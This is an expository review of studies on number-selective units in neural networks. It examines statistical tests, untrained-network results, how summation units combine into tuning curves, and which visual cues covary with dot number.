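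The same caution applies to the evidence for a compressed number scale. The team fitted a symmetric bell curve to each of the 16 averaged curves on linear, square-root, cube-root and logarithmic axes. The fit was significantly better on the three compressed axes than on the linear one, and did not differ significantly among those three. The width of the curves rose with preferred numerosity on the linear axis (correlation 0.96) but showed no clear trend on the logarithmic axis (0.20). These results match the recordings from monkeys. But each averaged curve counted equally in these comparisons, so the curve for 22, based on 19 units, had as much influence as the curve for one, based on 1,110.

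### Judging whether two pictures match

Nasr and colleagues next tested whether the 3,601 units carry enough information to compare numbers. They showed the network pairs of pictures and trained a decoder with 16 hidden units to judge, from the 3,601 units' responses, whether both pictures had the same number of dots. They did not change the object-recognition network. The decoder was right on 81% of new pairs.

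The second picture had 0.4, 0.7, 1, 1.3 or 1.6 times as many dots as the first. The team gives the chance level as 50%, which implies that half of the pairs had equal numbers of dots. If the five ratios had instead been equally common, a decoder that always answered "different" would have scored 80%. The actual decoder did not do this, since it answered "same" most often when the numbers were equal.

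The decoder made more mistakes when the two numbers were close together (the distance effect) and, for a given difference, when both numbers were large (the size effect). Monkeys and people show both effects. In this case the effects add little to the evidence from the tuning curves, because the decoder's only input was the responses those curves describe. If responses to 20 and 22 dots are nearly the same, any decoder that relies on them will confuse the two numbers. The team did not test a decoder on an equal number of units that had failed the number test, so the 81% does not show that the selective units were better for the task than others.

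When the decoder made an error, the units' average response to their preferred numerosity was 91% of its level on correct trials. Nasr and colleagues report the same effect in monkeys' number neurons. The similarity is less impressive than it looks, because the decoder can go wrong only when the units' responses to a picture are misleading, which makes a difference between correct and error trials almost inevitable. A monkey can make a mistake because its attention wanders or it releases the lever too early, so it is informative that its number neurons respond less when it is wrong. The team also scaled each unit so that its highest average response on correct trials was 1, which would tend to make responses on error trials look slightly weaker even without a real difference.

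### The share falls as images are added

Zhang and Wu trained a network of the same design on the same photographs and repeated the ANOVA with between 5 and 100 images for each combination of numerosity and stimulus set. The original experiment used seven. The share of number-selective units fell from 9.6% to about 2% with 20 images and to zero with 80. A few units that preferred 1, 2 or 4 items were the last to lose their selectivity and still had clear tuning curves with 50 images.

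Zhang and Wu then gave the network random weights and tested it with seven images per combination. 12.8% of the units passed, more than in the trained network, and their averaged curves also resembled those of monkey neurons. This share fell sharply as they added images, as it had in the trained network. They concluded that the original sample was too small and that the method could appear to find number units in any network.

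They considered number units in an untrained network absurd, and took their presence as evidence that the method was flawed. A NeurIPS reviewer questioned this, asking whether a convolutional network's architecture alone might support some estimate of number. Kim and colleagues took that view in 2021, when they presented number units in untrained networks as a discovery. The 12.8% shows that units can pass the test without training on objects, but not why they pass.

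The change in the share of number-selective units also undermines one parallel with animals. Nasr and colleagues noted that about 10% of neurons in animals without number training are selective for number, close to the network's 9.6%. With 20 images per combination instead of seven, the network's share would have been about 2%.

### Why more images remove the units

Zhang and Wu's main objection was that 336 images are far too few for a layer of 37,632 units. The size of the layer is not the problem, however, because each unit is tested separately. A larger layer produces more false positives, but the expected share of units that are false positives stays the same.

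Adding images also leaves that share at about 1%, so false positives cannot explain either the original 9.6% or the fall to zero.

The fall comes instead from the requirement that a unit show no significant effect of stimulus set and no significant interaction. As images are added, a unit that depends even slightly on dot size, spacing or shape will eventually fail this requirement.

We should expect slight dependence with these pictures. A single dot covers about 150 pixels in the standard set and 1,200 in the set with constant total area, and hardly any filter will respond identically to both.

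A simple calculation shows how little dependence on the stimulus set is needed. Suppose every unit that passed the original test really responds to number, and the stimulus set also accounts for 1.5% of the variance left after the other effects (Cohen's *f* of 0.125). The usual power formula for an ANOVA then predicts how many of these units would still pass with more images.

| Images per combination | Share if all are false positives | Share if the stimulus set has a slight effect | Share found |
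|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1% | 9.6% (starting point) | 9.6% |
| 20 | 1% | 2.2% | about 2% |
| 80 | 1% | below one unit in the layer | 0% |

The value of 1.5% best fits the result for 20 images, so the agreement in that row does not test the explanation. The same value gives the zero at 80 images without further adjustment. Real units will differ in how much they depend on the stimulus set, which would explain why a few lasted until 50 images.

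The published shares do not show whether units failed because of a main effect of stimulus set or an interaction between set and number. A unit that responded 5% more to large dots at every number but always peaked at four would fail because of the main effect, though it would still be a good indicator of four items. A unit that peaked at four in one set and at ten in another would fail because of the interaction, and it would not be tuned to number in any useful sense. Zhang and Wu could have separated the two cases by counting how many units failed each condition.

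Neither side's claim is entirely correct. Nasr and colleagues described their units as tuned to "abstract numerosity", but their test used too few images (seven per combination) to establish this, and larger samples show that other properties of the pictures also affect practically every unit. Their results are still good evidence that many units' responses vary with the number of dots, because false positives can account for only about a tenth of the 3,601 units.

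Zhang and Wu showed that the 9.6% share of number-selective units depends on the number of images and that training is not needed to reach it. They went too far in concluding that the absence of selective units at 80 images disproves a number sense in the network. With that many images, a unit fails the test if it has almost any dependence on other properties, however strongly it responds to number.

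### A network trained to classify number

Zhang and Wu also trained a network of the same design directly to identify the number of dots. They used 9,600 dot pictures from the three stimulus sets, each labelled with one of the 16 numerosities. On new pictures made in the same way, the network chose the correct number 95.6% of the time. The number test was passed by 68.4% of its units, and about 60% still passed when the test used 100 images per combination.

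This is a useful check on the diagnosis because it shows that a unit can pass with large samples. A unit has a good chance of passing only if the stimulus set explains no more than about a thousandth of the variance in its responses. Training had evidently made responses nearly the same across the three sets, which is unsurprising because ignoring the differences between sets helped the network match the labels. The units in the object-recognition network had no such training, and their responses clearly depend more on the properties that differ between the sets.

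The invariance did not extend far beyond the training pictures. When Zhang and Wu made object sizes vary 50% more than in training, accuracy fell to 64.2%, and the share of selective units dropped to zero at 100 images per combination. When they instead made object density vary 50% more, accuracy was 55.8%.

Although no unit passed the test on the pictures with more varied sizes, the network still identified the correct number out of 16 about ten times as often as chance. The count of selective units therefore does not reliably indicate how well a network distinguishes numbers.

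Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, found an even larger gap. They trained networks of a similar design on computer-made pictures of everyday objects and tested the units with 16,000 images. In a network trained only to recognise the objects, 0.39% of the final layer's units passed the number test. In a network trained to classify number, only 19 units (0.05%) passed, all of which preferred 28 or 30. Yet on pictures of familiar objects, this network scored 0.64 out of 1 for classifying number, while guessing would score about 0.06.

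Both shares of selective units are below the 1% expected to pass by chance if units' responses didn't depend on the images at all. With 16,000 images, the test would almost always detect a stimulus-set effect that accounts for 0.15% of the variance, so the diagnosis predicts these results. Brandes and colleagues conclude that their networks represent number in the combined activity of many units rather than in units tuned to particular numbers.

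Zhang and Wu drew a more positive conclusion from their own network's errors. When object sizes varied more, the network was right for 95.3% of pictures with one item, 91% with two and 88.3% with four, but only 36.3% with 30. They compared this to subitizing, the ability of people and some animals to recognise up to about four items at a glance. But the network could only answer 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30, with no 3. The numbers 1, 2 and 4 each differ from the nearest other answers by a factor of at least 1.5, while 28 and 30 differ by only about 7%. A network that judged all numbers with the same relative precision would also do best on 1, 2 and 4, without any special ability for small numbers.

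Several reviewers objected to this part of the paper. One was not surprised that a network does well on the pictures it was trained for and poorly on others, and doubted that changing the size of the dots was enough to establish subitizing. The NeurIPS area chair, who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, accepted the paper for its criticism of the original test. But the chair asked Zhang and Wu to claim only that the network performs better with changes to small numbers than to large ones. The published abstract follows this wording.

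### Effect sizes and the information in many units

This diagnosis makes one reviewer's request for effect sizes more important. With seven images per combination, a unit can pass the numerosity condition only if number accounts for at least about 10% of the variance left after the other effects. With 100 images, at the other end of Zhang and Wu's range, 0.6% is enough, so a unit can be "significant for number" with a much smaller effect.

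The same NeurIPS reviewer also questioned the focus on single units. The reviewer argued that a number sense is an ability, and that a network could have it without any tuned units if the information were spread across many units. Nor would a larger share of selective units necessarily improve the ability. The reviewer suggested training a simple decoder on the whole layer to see how well it could tell numbers apart.

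Cho and colleagues have since done this with AlexNet. They trained a linear decoder to identify the exact number of black and white dots, from 1 to 30, from the fifth layer's responses. The decoder was right 21.4% of the time with the untrained network and 29.2% with the network trained on photographs, against about 3% for guessing. When they trained the network on the same photographs with shuffled labels, accuracy fell to 4.9%. An untrained network's responses therefore carry a good deal of information about number, which training on correct labels increases somewhat and training on shuffled labels can almost eliminate.

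The difference between trained and untrained networks almost disappears on an easier task, picking the picture with more dots. A decoder using 256 number-selective units was correct 84.5% of the time with units from the untrained network and 85.4% with units from the trained one.

The trained and untrained networks differed again on a harder task, in which Cho and colleagues asked which of two pictures had the larger *proportion* of white dots. When that picture also had more white dots, the untrained network's responses gave 76.9% accuracy and the trained network's 78.9%. When it had fewer, accuracy fell to 49.9% for the untrained network, no better than guessing, and to 60.6% for the trained one. Training seems to make different quantities easier to separate, but this effect doesn't show up in the share of number-selective units, which was slightly lower after training in this study.

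### The next study from Nieder's laboratory

In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network for visual object recognition*, a study mainly about empty pictures, Nasr and Nieder (2021) tested the same network design with 0 to 4 dots and 40 images per combination. They found that 10.47% of units passed. They did not cite Zhang and Wu's paper or respond to its criticism, but their result seems to contradict Zhang and Wu, who found only about 2% with 20 images per combination.

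The two tests differ in ways that could explain the gap. The test with five numerosities and three stimulus sets had 15 combinations and 40 images per combination, for a total of 600 images. For detecting an overall effect of stimulus set, this is equivalent to 12 or 13 images per combination in the original design. The empty pictures were also identical in all three sets, so there were fewer differences between the sets for a unit to respond to.

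Nasr and Nieder also added noise by multiplying every convolutional unit's output by a random factor with a standard deviation of 15%. They did this because a deterministic network always responds identically to an empty picture, and an ANOVA requires some variation. Noise hides slight effects of the stimulus set, as a smaller sample does. For example, if the noise doubled the variation between images of the same kind, a unit with the slight dependence assumed in the table above would pass about 75% of the time, compared with about 72% in the original experiment. The 10.47% is therefore compatible with Zhang and Wu's results.

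The noise does make the network more like a brain, and if a unit's dependence on dot size is too small to notice against realistic noise, it may not matter in practice. But this argument only works if the added noise matches the variability of real neurons, and Nasr and Nieder chose the noise level without reporting a comparison between the two.

Nasr and Nieder also tested the network before training, averaging over 100 repetitions with new random weights. 16.91% of the units passed. More of them preferred numbers at the ends of the range than after training, which Nasr and Nieder took as a sign that many were summation units. The averaged responses were also much less consistent, with a typical standard error of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.043 after training.

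In 2019, Nasr and colleagues suggested that number selectivity could be a by-product of exposure to natural images. By 2021, Nasr and Nieder instead thought it originated in the layered processing of images itself, and that training on objects made the tuning more regular.

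## How number tuning is built from simpler responses

A layered network could produce number tuning in two steps. Some units respond a little more, or a little less, with each added item, and units in later layers combine these responses into a curve that peaks at a particular number. Roitman, Brannon and Platt suggested a similar arrangement for the monkey brain, and modellers have used it since the early 1990s. At first they wired both steps by hand. Later models learned one step or the other, and in the most recent ones both steps arise from random weights.

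### Early models

*Development of elementary numerical abilities* (Dehaene and Changeux, 1993) proposes a model to explain how infants and animals can recognise a number of items without language. The model first converts every object into a similar patch of activity, whatever its size, so the total activity depends on how many objects there are. Groups of units called summation clusters then add up this activity over the whole picture, and each cluster switches on when the total passes its own threshold. The cluster that switches on at three excites a detector for three items, and clusters with higher thresholds inhibit it.

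In a simplified version without noise, let *s<sub>k</sub>*(*n*) be 1 if there are at least *k* items and 0 otherwise. Then

*d<sub>k</sub>*(*n*) = *s<sub>k</sub>*(*n*) − *s*<sub>*k*+1</sub>(*n*)

is 1 when *n* equals *k* and 0 for every other number. Both terms only ever rise with *n*, and subtracting one from the other creates the peak.

*The Challenge of Modeling the Acquisition of Mathematical Concepts* notes that number perception is hardwired in this model, on the assumption that the ability is present at birth. The model shows that such a circuit would work, but it doesn't explain how a brain would acquire one.

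Verguts and Fias took up that question in 2004. *Possible dendritic contribution to unimodal numerosity tuning and Weber–Fechner law-dependent numerical cognition* summarises their simulations. Tuned units could develop through unsupervised learning, which needs no labels, if the network had summation units from the start, and summation units could develop through supervised learning if it started with tuned units. Verguts and Fias did not show that both could develop together from a map of where the objects are. Their input also avoided the problem of object size, which real pictures pose. Zorzi and Testolin (2018), in *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense*, point out that this kind of input leaves out size because it represents *n* items by *n* active units. Adding up the active units then gives the number directly.

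Neuroscientists often treat the two kinds of response as rival codes for number. *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?* (Chen and Verguts, 2013) describes this debate. In these models the two responses are successive stages of one circuit, so the code that researchers find could depend on where in the circuit they record.

### Rising responses learned from unlabelled pictures

In *Emergence of a 'visual number sense' in hierarchical generative models*, Stoianov and Zorzi (2012) replaced the artificial input with pictures. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 51,200 black-and-white images, each containing up to 32 objects of varying size in random places. The network learned only to regenerate the images from its own internal responses and was never given the number of objects.

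To find out what units in the second layer responded to, Stoianov and Zorzi fitted each unit's response with

*r* = β<sub>N</sub> log *n* + β<sub>A</sub> log *A* + constant

where *A* is the total area of the objects. They called a unit a numerosity detector if β<sub>N</sub> was large, in either direction, and β<sub>A</sub> was close to zero. By the terms used here these were summation units, since their responses had no peak. Their average activity followed log *n* closely (*R*² = 0.82) and stayed much the same when total area changed.

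The first layer helps explain this. Most of its units responded to a small spot that was brighter or darker than its surroundings. More objects activate more of these units, but larger objects may do so too. A few units responded to total area instead and inhibited the numerosity detectors. If the combined activity of the spot units is roughly *an* + *bA*, where *n* is the number of objects and *A* is their total area, then subtracting *bA* leaves *an*, which depends only on number. The real network is more complicated, but Stoianov and Zorzi found that a weighted sum of the two groups' activity predicted the detectors' activity well. The network therefore does not have to pick out individual objects and convert them to a standard size, as Dehaene and Changeux's model did.

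A decoder trained on the second layer could tell whether a new image had more objects than a reference number, either 8 or 16, with 93% accuracy. Its errors depended on the ratio of the two numbers and were the same for both references, as Weber's law predicts. Stoianov and Zorzi measured the decoder's precision by the Weber fraction *w*. Twice *w* is roughly the proportion by which a number must differ from the reference for the decoder to be right 95% of the time. The network's *w* was 0.15, so it could reliably tell 21 objects from 16. Human adults have about the same *w*. In further tests with constant object size, constant total area, mixed shapes or different densities, the network's *w* stayed between 0.13 and 0.17.

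Although the images were unlabelled, their simplicity may have made number easier to learn. They varied in little except the number, size, shape and position of the objects, so any efficient description of them would have to reflect number to some extent. Stoianov and Zorzi left open whether the same would happen with natural images, where number is less prominent.

Zorzi and Testolin later measured how much this ability depends on learning. They built the spot detectors into the first layer and gave the second layer random weights. Before any learning, a decoder reached a Weber fraction of about 0.35, which improved to 0.20 as the second layer learned from unlabelled images. The decoder therefore needed two numbers to differ by about 70% with the random layer and 40% with the trained one. The random layer already supported a good deal of numerical ability, though it relied on the built-in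 spot detectors.

Zorzi and Testolin also describe a simulation that used evolution instead of learning. In it, 200 artificial animals searched a grid for food, and those that collected it faster left more offspring, which inherited their network weights with small mutations. The networks evolved units whose responses rose or fell with the amount of food. But the simulation presented *n* pieces of food as *n* active inputs, as in Verguts and Fias's model. With this input, the response of a unit with mostly positive weights would rise with the amount of food even if its weights were random, so we can learn little from this result about how a network could extract number from an image.

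### Number and the capacity to store a picture

How much does a network need to record about a picture before a decoder can recover the number of items? D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, studied this with variational autoencoders, networks that compress each picture into a noisy internal code and rebuild the picture from it. Training reduces

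*L* = *D* + β |*R* − *C*|

where *D* is the reconstruction error, *R* is a measure of the information in the code, *C* is the capacity chosen by the researchers, and β sets how strictly *R* has to match *C*. They measured information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and trained networks with 14 capacities between 50 and 5,000 nats. The 50,000 training pictures each showed between 1 and 50 black squares.

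As capacity grew, the decoder's average error and Weber fraction both fell along a power law towards a minimum. At a capacity of 5,000 nats, its estimates were off by 1.71 items on average and its Weber fraction was 0.11, slightly better than human adults usually manage. A similar network that was also given the correct numbers during training performed similarly. Networks with little capacity underestimated large numbers, as people do when their view of a display is restricted.

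Recording which of 50 numbers a picture shows takes at most ln 50, or about 3.9 nats. Even the smallest network had more than ten times that capacity, but it was trained to rebuild pixels, which gave number no priority. D'Amato and colleagues estimate that recording the position and size of every square in the fullest pictures takes about 511 nats. Number seems to become available as the network stores more of the whole scene. The largest network's code did partly separate number from size and spacing, but these results give little reason to think that the networks encode number in preference to other properties of a scene.

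The decoder estimated number with a weighted sum of the values in the code, so it was in effect a summation unit whose output rose with the number of items. A network can therefore support accurate estimates of number without any tuned units.

### From rising and falling responses to a peak

To see how a peak can arise, it helps to measure number on a logarithmic axis, *x* = log₂ *n*, so that 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 items become 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Suppose one unit's response is a straight line that rises with *x* and another's is a straight line that falls. Any weighted sum of the two is

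*w*₁(*a* + *bx*) + *w*₂(*c* − *dx*) = (*w*₁*a* + *w*₂*c*) + (*w*₁*b* − *w*₂*d*)*x*

which is another straight line. It may rise, fall or stay flat, but it can't have a peak in the middle.

Rectification, which sets negative totals to zero, changes this by putting a bend in each line. Take a rising unit that responds only above four items, max(0, *x* − 2), and a falling unit that responds only below four, max(0, 2 − *x*). A unit in the next layer with a bias of 2 and a weight of −1 from each of them has the response

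*r* = max(0, 2 − max(0, *x* − 2) − max(0, 2 − *x*))

| Number of items | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Falling unit | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit in the next layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The new unit prefers four items because neither input suppresses it there. With weights of +1 and no bias, its responses would instead form a valley (2, 1, 0, 1, 2). Because the inputs here are rectified straight lines, at least one weight must be negative to produce a peak. Inputs that level off at high responses could produce a peak with positive weights alone.

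Two rising units can also produce the same peak, without a falling unit. If one rises over the whole range (0, 1, 2, 3, 4) and the other rises only above four items (0, 0, 0, 1, 2), subtracting twice the second response from the first gives 0, 1, 2, 1, 0. Dehaene and Changeux use a similar arrangement, in which a cluster with a low threshold excites the detector and clusters with higher thresholds inhibit it.

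The tuned curve is symmetric on a logarithmic axis, as in monkeys, but only because the inputs were straight lines on that axis. If the inputs had been straight lines on a linear axis, the peak would have been symmetric there instead. A network that follows Weber's law must therefore compress number before or while it forms the peak.

Pooling is one possible source of compression. Suppose a pooling unit covers a tenth of the picture and responds fully if at least one dot falls in that area. With randomly placed dots, the chance that it responds is 1 − 0.9*ⁿ*, which is 0.19 for 2 dots, 0.34 for 4, 0.57 for 8 and 0.81 for 16. Each doubling of the number of dots adds a broadly similar amount, so over this range the average response grows roughly with the logarithm of number, without any learning.

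### Number units in an untrained AlexNet

In *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Kim, Jang and colleagues, from the same laboratory as Baek and colleagues, reported that random weights can produce both steps. In an AlexNet with random weights, 8.52% of the units in the last convolutional layer (about 3,700 of 43,264) were number-selective, far more than the roughly 1% expected by chance. In an earlier version, presented at the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), the team shuffled the weights of a trained AlexNet, which keeps the overall mix of large and small weights but destroys the learned filters.

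Zhang and Wu had already found number-selective units in an untrained network and took them as a sign that the test was faulty. Kim and colleagues had further reasons to take such units seriously. One was that the units' responses could be used to compare numbers even when total area or dot size conflicted with number, as explained in KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021), a summary from the team's own university. For example, if the picture with more dots had the smaller total area, a decoder that relied on area alone would choose the wrong picture.

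The comparison task cannot establish that the units encode abstract number independently of other visual cues, although the university's summary concludes that they do. When number conflicts with area or size, a decoder can still succeed by using another cue that grows with number, or a combination of cues. According to *Counting Training Creates Number-Biased Representations in Deep Neural Networks*, decoders also recover area from untrained networks more easily than number.

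Kim and colleagues' second reason was a mechanism for the tuning. They found units in earlier layers whose responses steadily rose or fell as the number of items increased, and they traced the tuned units' preferences to combinations of these responses. The arrangement is the same as in the worked example, except that nobody chose the network's weights. This mechanism could also explain the units that Zhang and Wu found.

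Hannagan, Nieder and colleagues (2017) earlier proposed a different way to get number neurons from random connections. In their theory, each number is a pattern of activity across many units, and multiplying that pattern by a fixed random matrix gives the pattern for the next number. This explains how a circuit could represent a series of numbers without learning them. Kim and colleagues' mechanism starts from an image, so it must also explain how the circuit extracts number from that image.

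### Why random weights sometimes produce a peak

A unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer adds up well over a thousand inputs. Each input has its own curve against number, and the random weights decide how much each curve adds or subtracts. Before rectification, the unit's total is approximately

*f*(*z*) = *a* + *Sz* + ½*Cz*²

where *z* is log₂ *n* measured from the middle of the range, so that 1 to 16 items run from −2 to 2. *S* is the overall slope and *C* the overall bend. Both are sums of many randomly weighted terms, so they follow bell curves centred on zero. A peak inside the range requires the curve to bend downwards (*C* < 0) and not to be too steep (|*S*| < 2|*C*|). If slope and bend are independent, with standard deviations σ*<sub>S</sub>* and σ*<sub>C</sub>*, the probability of such a peak is

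(1/π) arctan(2σ*<sub>C</sub>* / σ*<sub>S</sub>*)

If the bend is typically a tenth as large as the slope, this comes to about 6%, and if it is a fifth as large, to about 12%. These ratios are illustrative, so the results are not predictions of the 8.52% that Kim and colleagues found, which also includes units that prefer the smallest or largest numerosity in the range. The calculation does show that peaks require some bend, but that even slight bends should make them common in a layer of 43,264 units.

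It also explains why units most often prefer the smallest and largest numbers. With a bend a tenth as large as the slope, about 94% of curves are highest at one end of the range. Not all units with such curves will pass the number test, but many that do should prefer the smallest or largest number shown. In Nasr and Nieder's networks, more units preferred the ends of the range before training than after, which fits this expectation.

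Inside the range, the model spreads the peaks almost evenly along the logarithmic axis, where large numbers lie close together. In the usual set of 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30, the stretch of the axis closest to 2 is about seven times as long as the stretch closest to 20, so about seven times as many units should prefer 2. In Nasr and colleagues' trained network, 826 units preferred 2 and only 24 preferred 20, a ratio of about 34. Compression alone can explain why more units prefer small numbers, but not the size of the difference in that network.

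### Why silencing summation units changed so little

Nasr and colleagues concluded that number detectors do not need summation units, because silencing these units hardly changed the tuning in their trained network. The decoder's accuracy at matching numbers fell only from 81% to 77%, and they had expected a slight drop because some of the silenced units were inputs to the decoder.

The results may be compatible, because the experiment silenced few units. Summation units made up 2.3% of the third-to-last layer, 0.9% of the next and 0.5% of the last. Each of these layers has 37,632 units, so silencing the roughly 870 summation units in the third-to-last layer left nearly 98% of the inputs to the layer above. If all inputs contribute about equally and independently, a total that loses 2.3% of its terms still correlates at about 0.99 with the original, so silencing almost any group of that size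 would leave most tuning curves intact.

The experiment also did not silence units whose responses rose with number but depended on dot size too. Such units could still help to build a peak if their responses to dot size cancelled out in the next layer. Even the falling unit in the worked example would not have been silenced, because a straight line explains only about 29% of its variation over the 16 numerosities, and the definition required more than half.

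Tuning could also begin before the three layers for which Nasr and colleagues report summation units. If a peak has already formed in an earlier layer, later layers can simply pass it on. The networks also differ, because Nasr and colleagues' network had learned to recognise objects, and training might build tuned units in a way that random weights do not.

A stronger experiment would silence every unit whose response rises or falls with number, including those that also respond to other properties, and compare the effect with silencing as many other units. If most units in a layer change with number to some degree, this would leave few inputs to the next layer, and the result could be hard to interpret. Researchers could instead subtract only the part of each unit's response that rises or falls steadily with number. If Kim and colleagues' mechanism is right, doing this in one layer should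 remove much of the number tuning that first appears in the next.

### Proportions and differences

The same mechanism should produce other kinds of tuning if its inputs increase with other quantities. In *Comparison of visual quantities in untrained neural networks*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2023) searched randomly initialised networks for units that compare two quantities, which newborn animals can also do. They found some units selective for the proportion between the quantities and others selective for the difference.

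An earlier conference abstract on this work, *Spontaneous emergence of magnitude comparison units in untrained deep neural networks* (Choi, 2022), gives more detail. The researchers showed an untrained AlexNet pictures containing both white and black dots. Some units preferred a particular proportion of white to black dots, and others a particular difference, regardless of the total number of dots. In an earlier layer, they found units whose responses rose with the number of white dots or the number of black dots. Connecting these rising responses through random weights produced both kinds of comparison unit. This supports the mechanism more directly than finding rising and tuned units in the same network, because it shows that the rising responses are enough to produce the tuned units.

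Choi also reports that the shape of the rising curves determines which kind of selectivity results. A simple case shows why. Let *w* be the number of white dots and *b* the number of black dots. If the responses are logarithmic, subtracting one from the other gives

log₂ *w* − log₂ *b* = log₂(*w*/*b*)

which depends only on the ratio. A picture with 4 white and 2 black dots gives the same value as one with 8 and 4. If the responses are straight lines in *w* and *b*, the subtraction gives *w* − *b*, which is 2 for the first picture and 4 for the second. Two bends, as in the worked example, can then turn either quantity into a peak at a preferred value. One random network could contain both kinds of unit if its rising responses differ in how strongly they level off.

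If such units share their inputs, some might be selective for more than one quantity. Cho (2026), in *Multiple numerical representations within single units of deep neural networks*, tested this in an untrained AlexNet with pictures that varied the total number of dots, the proportion of white dots and the difference between the numbers of white and black dots. Of the units selective for total number, 2.82% were also selective for the proportion and 1.06% for the difference, which is 2.04 and 2.29 times the shares expected by chance.

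Cho takes the overlap as evidence that feedforward connections alone can support several numerical selectivities in shared units. But the overlap is small, and it could exceed chance by this much without any shared numerical circuitry. Suppose half the units in a layer are silent for nearly all the pictures, so they cannot pass any test of selectivity. In the other half, selectivity for number and selectivity for proportion are independent. If chance is calculated as the share of number-selective units in the whole layer times the share of proportion-selective units, the overlap will be exactly twice chance. Calculating chance only from units that respond to a reasonable number of pictures would show whether any excess remains.

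## Number or visual cues that vary with number

A network can build number tuning from units whose responses rise with the number of dots in an image. Those units may be responding to area, edges or crowding instead, because these usually increase with number. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have varied number independently of size and spacing, looked for simple image statistics that correlate with number, and replaced the dots with realistic objects.

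### Why another cue always changes

Suppose that *n* dots of radius *r* lie in a circular field. Their total area is *n*π*r*², so doubling the number of dots doubles the total area unless each dot shrinks to half its area. If the dots shrink this much, the total length of their edges still grows by 41%, because halving a dot's area shortens its edge by only about 29%. Keeping the total edge length constant would require halving every radius, which would halve the total area. Doubling the number of dots also doubles their density unless the field's area also doubles.

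In 2015, DeWind and others introduced a way of designing dot pictures that makes these trade-offs explicit. It uses number and two combined measures:

*Size* = area of one dot × total area of all dots

*Spacing* = area of the field × field area per dot

Researchers can vary number, size and spacing independently. On logarithmic scales, every other cue is a weighted sum of these three. Park and Huber (2022), in *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization*, give the weights below. The last column is calculated from those weights.

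| Cue | Weight of log number | Weight of log size | Weight of log spacing | Change when number doubles and size and spacing stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of one dot | −½ | ½ | 0 | × 0.71 |
| Total area | ½ | ½ | 0 | × 1.41 |
| Total perimeter | ¾ | ¼ | 0 | × 1.68 |
| Area of the field | ½ | 0 | ½ | × 1.41 |
| Field area per dot | −½ | 0 | ½ | × 0.71 |
| Share of the field covered | 0 | ½ | −½ | × 1 |

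Even with size and spacing fixed, most visual cues still change with number. Total perimeter correlates most closely with number, so it is the hardest cue to rule out.

DeWind later asked the same question about networks in *The number sense is an emergent property of a deep convolutional neural network* (2019). Brandes and colleagues list this paper among the studies that found number-selective units in networks trained on objects.

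### Measuring what a network relies on

Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, used the three axes to compare people with networks. Forty students saw 300 pairs of dot pictures, each for a quarter of a second, and chose the one with more dots. The pictures had 7 to 28 dots, and size and spacing varied over equally wide ranges. The students were right 83% of the time. Leaving out a small allowance for random guesses, the team modelled the chance of choosing the right-hand picture as

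*P* = Φ(β₀ + β<sub>N</sub> log₂ *q*<sub>N</sub> + β<sub>Sz</sub> log₂ *q*<sub>Sz</sub> + β<sub>Sp</sub> log₂ *q*<sub>Sp</sub>)

where each *q* is the ratio between the two pictures in number, size or spacing, β₀ allows for a preference for one side, and Φ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1.

A person can have a large β<sub>N</sub> without using number. Given the weights in the table, someone who judged only total area would have equal β<sub>N</sub> and β<sub>Sz</sub>, and someone who judged only total perimeter would have a β<sub>N</sub> three times as large as β<sub>Sz</sub>. The team therefore treated the three β values as a vector and measured its angle from the axis of each cue. The angle from the number axis would be 0° for someone who judged only number, 18° for only total perimeter and 45° for only total area.

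The networks were of the same general type as Stoianov and Zorzi's and learned from 65,912 unlabelled dot pictures. The team tested 144 networks with varying layer sizes and starting weights, once after one pass through the pictures and again after 200 passes. For each test, they trained a new linear decoder to pick the picture with more dots.

| | Angle from number | Angle from total perimeter |
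|---|---|---|
| Networks after one pass | 15.6° | 11.7° |
| Networks after 200 passes | 4.5° | 16.0° |
| Adults | 10.8° | 18.4° |

After one pass, the networks' choices matched total perimeter more closely than number. After 200 passes, they matched number more closely than the adults' choices did. The decoder was trained the same way both times, so the improvement came from the networks' internal responses. Children change in the same direction between the age of four and adulthood, relying more on number and less on size and spacing.

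The comparison somewhat favors the networks, because their decoders learned from 15,200 pairs labeled with the correct answers, while the students got feedback only on a few practice trials. With that much feedback, a decoder can learn to discount size and spacing wherever the network's responses allow it. Size or spacing reliably influenced 35 of the 40 students.

Testolin and colleagues also tested, without a decoder, which cues best predicted how much a network's internal responses differed between two pictures. After one pass, the best predictor was the outline around the whole group of dots (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.51 for number). After 200 passes, number and total perimeter were tied at 0.33, with the outline at 0.30. These networks thus represent number along with several other properties, and a decoder can be trained to find it.

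### Contrast energy

A single image statistic might follow the number of dots whatever their size and spacing. *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations* (Paul, van Ackooij and colleagues, 2022) proposes aggregate Fourier power. Fourier analysis describes an image as a sum of striped patterns of different widths and orientations, and aggregate Fourier power is the total strength of those patterns. Neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to contrast at particular stripe widths and orientations, so their combined response might follow this total.

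This total hardly depends on dot size because two effects cancel. For coarse stripes, a dot contributes strength in proportion to its area. The range of stripes over which this holds, up to the first width at which the dot contributes nothing, is inversely proportional to that area. A large dot and a small one therefore add the same total. When several dots lie at random positions, their stripes partly cancel, and the total grows roughly with √*n*. Paul and colleagues found that the total grew as about *n*<sup>0.47</sup>, changed little with dot size and increased slightly with spacing.

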